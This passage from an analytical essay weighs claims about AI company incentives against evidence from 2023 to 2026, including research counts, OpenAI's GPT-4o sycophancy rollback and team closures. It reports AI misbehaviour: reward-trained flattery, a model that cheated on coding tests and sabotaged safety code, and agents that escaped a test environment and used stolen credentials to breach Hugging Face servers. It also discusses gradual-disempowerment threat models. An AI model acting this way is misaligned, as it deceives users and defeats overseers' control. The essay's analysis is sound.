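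Dai did not answer this comment. Another reader came closest to a defence, arguing that technology isn't deterministic and that catastrophe depends on people giving up power step by step. But the same reader thought "the same old boring capitalism" was largely driving them to do it, and so conceded most of the point about competition. Dai could reply that a law binding both firms would solve the problem in the example, and that a society acts as "we" by passing such laws.

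*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains why that remedy might fail. It was not a response to Dai, although David Krueger worked on both this paper and the RLHF survey that Peter linked. The paper argues that humanity could permanently lose control without any AI plotting to take it. Economies and governments serve people tolerably well partly because they depend on people. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour make up about 60% of national income, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. A state funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to keep them content.

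If AI does the work more cheaply, those reasons weaken. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose to firms that don't, and people stop investing in skills that they expect machines to replace. The winners can then spend their money on influencing governments, so the laws that would have restrained both kinds of firm never pass. At first people might become richer while losing their influence over the economy. In the worst case they could no longer afford land, energy or food. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this, and that making each AI system follow its designers' intentions would not be enough.

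This theoretical argument assumes that AI will eventually replace human labour across nearly the whole economy, which earlier technologies never did. If it is right, much of Dai's essay is right too. Delegation itself would be the danger, intent alignment wouldn't remove it, and the important questions would belong to politics and economics as much as to computer science. But in this argument, competition forces people to delegate, even those who can see where it leads.

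Anthropic is a useful test because few companies have worried more publicly about losing control of AI. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) cites the company's share prospectus as saying that Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code in September 2026 and that each engineer was contributing more than 45 times the daily volume of 2024. The company does not specify what counts as a contribution. Volume is also a poor measure of delegation. If engineers wrote all the code in 2024 and still wrote just as much by hand, a 45-fold increase would put Claude's share at about 98% even though they had handed over none of their old work.

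A better measure is the share of research that Claude leads, meaning that it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. Huamani reports that this share rose from nothing in February to 26% in August. In about 90% of Anthropic's research and development, Claude did at least large chunks of the work under close human direction. The company has promised to publish such measures regularly, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). These are Anthropic's own estimates, and it benefits from high ones because it sells Claude to programmers. Even so, people who say they fear the consequences of delegating research to Claude have delegated a lot of it in six months.

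The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, which covers the company's report on AI that helps build AI, describes human code review as the new bottleneck. The effective-altruist commenter would expect competition to put pressure on that review next, since a rival that reviewed less would move faster.

Anthropic believes the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" the most advanced AI development, as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. But it argues, The Next Web reports, that a pause by one laboratory would only change who leads. It proposes a verifiable arrangement among several laboratories in several countries.

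Dai was cynical about OpenAI's version of the argument about who leads, and *What just happened?* gives her some support. It suggests that OpenAI's researchers justified releasing ChatGPT on the grounds that someone else would do it otherwise, and points out that the "someone else" was most likely another group of researchers who had also entered the field to make AI safe and were telling themselves the same thing. Those people knew one another and could have tried to agree on restraint, and in that sense Dai was right to insist on human decisions. By 2026, though, one company's refusal would have achieved little. Restraint might still have worked, but only if rivals in different countries agreed to it together and checked that the others had kept to it.

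## The claim about company incentives against the record since 2023

Dai's suspicion about incentives is too broad to check as a whole, but later evidence bears on three narrower claims within it: that companies' safety research follows product value, that preference training rewards answers that merely sound good, and that companies put commercial aims ahead of safety when the two conflict. Dai did not predict particular events, and the studies and company decisions below were not responses to her essay.

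Finding that a piece of safety research also helps sales would prove little. A bank wants a chatbot that strangers can't manipulate, and so does anyone worried about terrorists using it. To show that companies use safety to disguise a commercial aim, a critic would need evidence that they neglect safety work they can't sell, or drop it when it interferes with their business.

### What the companies study

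In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams collected 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse. They assigned each paper to one area, then considered how work in each area might improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful.

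| Research area | Papers | Expected benefit to the product |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | Large, and quick for methods such as RLHF |
| Interpretability | 19 | Indirect but possibly significant |
| Robustness | 10 | Allows use in higher-stakes settings |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 9 | Some insight into improving models |
| Power-seeking by AI systems | 3 | Could make models less useful |
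| Honesty | 3 | Large |
| Alternatives to today's training methods | 2 | Unlikely soon |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 | None, beyond wider deployment |
| Models built to display a fault | 1 | Little |
| Safe interaction between AI systems | 0 | Valuable as agents spread |
| Containing untrustworthy models | 0 | None, beyond wider deployment |

The areas with a clear benefit to the product (human feedback, robustness and honesty) account for 44 of the 80 papers, and the five with little or no benefit for only eight. This roughly fits Dai's claim, but the details fit less well. Delaney and colleagues thought research on honesty would be extremely valuable to companies, yet they found three papers on it, compared with 19 on interpretability. Besides RLHF, the human feedback category also covers speculative methods, most of which were not ready for any product. One example is debate, in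 which two AI systems argue before a human judge.

The counts leave out unpublished work and have no comparison group. University researchers may have written just as much about human feedback, simply because it worked. Delaney and colleagues also reasoned about the incentives without inside evidence of how the companies chose their projects.

Delaney and colleagues expected that companies would still find it unattractive to deliberately build models with a fault, since publishing the results could cause alarm, invite regulation and create legal liability. Anthropic has continued to build them, including in a 2025 experiment where a model that learned to cheat on programming tests went on to sabotage safety code. Delaney and colleagues had allowed for this exception because Anthropic's researchers pioneered the approach, but it still counts against the idea that companies only fund safety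 work that sells.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) provide the missing comparison in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (the same three plus Meta and Microsoft) or six American universities. They classed 1,178 of these as research on safety and reliability, with the help of a language model. They also searched titles and abstracts for words related to high-risk uses and effects, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. If half of a paper's authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got credit for half a paper.

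By this count, 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with the high-risk topics. That gap is small, but the proportional differences were larger on some individual topics. About 16 of every 1,000 company papers dealt with accuracy, which covers hallucinations and coding errors, compared with 8 of every 1,000 university papers. For medicine the rates were 6 and 15, and for misinformation 5 and 15. The companies therefore published relatively more on the fault that paying customers are likely to notice first, which supports Dai's claim more than the overall figures do. But reducing errors also improves safety, since a chatbot that invents a drug dose could harm someone.

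The keyword search is crude. Strauss and colleagues' classification counted only 26% of the medical papers as safety research, so much of the universities' lead in medicine may come from studies of how to use AI in hospitals. On behavioural risks such as persuasion and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users), companies and universities published at the same rate, about 4 papers in 1,000. The companies devoted 16% of their papers to safety and reliability, compared with 12% for the universities.

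Strauss and colleagues blame the gaps on commercial incentives and on what they call "x-risk" ideology, which treats the model itself as the source of danger and so favours testing it before release. The second explanation fits poorly with Dai's argument that companies were neglecting catastrophe for the sake of the product, since part of Strauss and colleagues' complaint is that a focus on catastrophe leads companies to neglect the product's users. Counting papers can't distinguish between the two explanations, but it does show that companies publish little about how their products affect people, which was closer to the concern of Dai's colleagues in AI ethics and fairness.

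Among large research areas, interpretability is the best counterexample to the claim that companies do the research that helps them sell products. Delaney and colleagues found 12 interpretability papers by Anthropic, and suggest that the company's values and history may explain this work better than general corporate incentives do. They also mention ordinary business reasons, such as attracting technical staff with impressive results and understanding a model well enough that the company may be able to build a better one.

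In December 2026, Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team was shifting from trying to explain neural networks completely to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Complete explanations had proved difficult, but translating a model's internal activity into text was working well enough that Anthropic used the method in some of its working monitors.

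The change fits both Dai's claim about incentives and a concern for safety. A reader sympathetic to Dai could see a company giving up patient science for tools that help it run its products. Researchers who expected dangerous systems soon would also choose work that could help in time, and the stated purpose is still safety. Lindsey also says that the new tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence, which would be an odd admission if the aim were to advertise them. The change would be easier to interpret if the monitors' findings one day gave Anthropic a reason to delay a profitable model.

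### Rewarding the answer people like

There is much stronger evidence that preference training can reward the wrong thing. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI explained the failure a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

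OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In OpenAI's early assessment, this signal and other changes, including some to the model's memory of past conversations, had each looked beneficial alone. Together they seem to have weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

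An invented example shows how a modest change can have this effect. Suppose training combines two scores, with a weight w on the users' thumbs:

Total = (1 − w) × main score + w × thumbs score

A candid answer gets 0.8 on the main score and 0.4 from users, while a flattering answer gets 0.6 and 0.9. If the user score has a weight of w = 0.2, the candid answer scores higher overall, by 0.72 to 0.66. At w = 0.3, the same flattering answer scores higher, by 0.69 to 0.68, so training pushes the model towards flattery. The two answers score equally at w = 2/7, or about 29%.

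OpenAI's checks before release mostly looked good, and a small number of users in a trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but its pre-release checks included no specific test for it. The company gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and released the update. By Sunday 27 April it could see that this was a mistake. It changed the model's instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

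This supports Dai's worry about training a chatbot to please. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, argue that the problem is general because people reward agreement more consistently than correction, especially when a correction threatens their identity or status. They add that commercial pressure also encourages agreement.

But OpenAI's account also qualifies the claim. If another reward signal had been limiting the flattery, then training on rewards does not inevitably produce it, and the result depends on what the company measures and how much weight it gives each measure. The quick reversal also shows that commercial pressure can work against flattery. Flattery that users notice makes the product worse, so OpenAI had business as well as safety reasons to remove it.

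That pressure works less well on flattery that people enjoy. Dai's later study of Reddit posts found emotional attachment to ChatGPT increasing months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged the problem. OpenAI said in its first statement after the April failure, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily. That should help with flattery that users later regret, but users can stay satisfied with bad advice for years.

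Kazeev and Phan would judge advice by its results, such as whether the business plan worked. They warn that a system trained only on results could learn to tell comforting lies because they help people stick to their medical treatment, so they require the system to be honest however good the outcome of a lie might be. OpenAI made the more modest promise to test for sycophancy and to block a release over behaviour problems even when users seemed to like the new model, which would sometimes mean overruling its own customers.

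### When safety gets in the way

Most of the recorded conflicts involve OpenAI, so they provide much less evidence about Anthropic. The record is also skewed, because resignations make news but a release that a company quietly delays for safety reasons usually doesn't.

OpenAI created its Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems more intelligent than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Less than a year later, it disbanded the team, which had about 25 people. Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, citing half a dozen anonymous sources, that the team never came close to receiving that share. Managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips, and the shortage held up its more ambitious ideas.

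Jan Leike, who had led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Sutskever left the same week but said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI.

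The promise was ambiguous, which helps OpenAI's case. According to one of Kahn's sources, nobody told the team whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or a small amount at first and most of it in the fourth year. Under the last reading, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise by May 2024, even if the team had received little. But OpenAI closed the team before the fourth year. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike that safety work had to keep up with each new model, and described an approach centred on testing models under development. That is a respectable view of how to do safety research, but it favours research on the next product over research on systems that don't exist yet.

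This event supports the claim that commercial aims prevail more strongly than any of the others. OpenAI had publicly committed to the kind of long-term work that Dai thought incentives would squeeze out, and Leike, who was in charge of it, blamed products for the result. He was not a neutral witness, but five of Kahn's sources backed his account of the computing shortage. He evidently still thought such work was possible at a company, since he joined Anthropic the same month.

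The public record may also understate the criticism. Kahn reports that departing OpenAI employees had to sign agreements that let the company take back their shares if they criticised it. Altman said he hadn't known about the provision, was embarrassed by it and would change it.

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team ended in October 2024 when its leader resigned, and the company closed its Mission Alignment team in February 2026 after 16 months, according to The Next Web. These closures are weaker evidence, because a company can close a team and continue its work elsewhere. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, but the company denied disbanding it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). A spokesperson said senior researchers in each risk area now reported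 to the head of safety.

OpenAI's restructuring shows that outside authorities can change a company's plans. OpenAI originally planned to end its nonprofit's control of the for-profit arm, but it dropped that plan to win the approval of the attorneys general of California and Delaware, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Under the final arrangement of October 2025, the for-profit became a public benefit corporation and the nonprofit kept control, along with shares that Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, valued at about $130 billion in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025).

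California's attorney general told Fortune (2025) that his office had won concessions to protect the charity's assets and prioritize safety. Critics of the plan at Not For Private Gain particularly welcomed a condition requiring the corporation's directors to consider only the charitable mission when deciding safety and security issues. As written, this condition goes further than Anthropic's public benefit structure, which did not reassure Dai in 2023.

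The company's first plan supports Dai's view of what it wanted. The outcome counts against any suggestion that commercial aims must win. But state officials secured the condition, which fits her broader advice to look beyond the companies for protection. It is unclear whether the condition will change any decision, since the directors still decide what the mission requires, and the nonprofit that oversees them now owns a large stake in the company and benefits from its success.

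The dismissals of October 2026 are harder to judge. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. On 2 October, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) mentioned reports that some of the information allegedly shared may have gone to an outside safety organisation. A week later OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

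*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the researchers give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him for how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, although talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought METR in after a group of its AI agents escaped from a test environment in July and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. (That incident is also relevant to Peter's objection to Dai, since the agents took access that nobody had given them.) Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and the researchers wrote in their letter that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

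Both accounts could be partly true. A laboratory has good reasons to guard technical secrets, including safety, but it can also easily use a secrecy rule to get rid of critics. Outsiders can't tell which happened here without seeing the policies and the messages, so the firings add little to the case for or against Dai's claim. The three researchers also feared that OpenAI's statements to staff and the public about the dismissals had made employees less willing to disagree openly about safety.

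### Companies propose a limit

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that people should keep building smarter AI, but that leading laboratories should agree on how far it may exceed human ability. A laboratory would have to show that its safeguards worked before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. Faisal (2026) quotes them in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* as saying they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

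This is a clear change from OpenAI's position in 2023, which Dai mocked, that stopping would be risky and difficult. It also partly addresses the competition problem, since a shared limit would remove the advantage of ignoring it. However, OpenAI has not yet given up anything under the offer, and a limit agreed among the leading companies could protect their lead.

Much depends on how anyone would measure the limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities that the model gave to each of the N words that actually came next, then

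Perplexity = exp[−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N]

A model that always gives the correct word a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it 1/2 has a perplexity of 2, so lower perplexity means better prediction. Perplexity is appealing because laboratories can compare models using a single number, provided they all use the same text and count words in the same way.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit on perplexity would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward. Using reinforcement learning to train a model to write software can make it much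 better at that job without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a laboratory near the limit would put its effort into such training.

Dai warned people who fear catastrophe not to rely on those who stand to gain most from AI. The exchange gives some reason to soften that warning, because a rival with its own commercial interests publicly identified faults in OpenAI's measure and released data that others can use. But it also shows why she gave the warning, since two companies were discussing which measure should restrain them both, and either could benefit from one that was lenient towards its own methods. The offer will become better evidence of their intentions if outsiders find that a finished model exceeds the limit and the company withholds it for that reason, even though customers want it.
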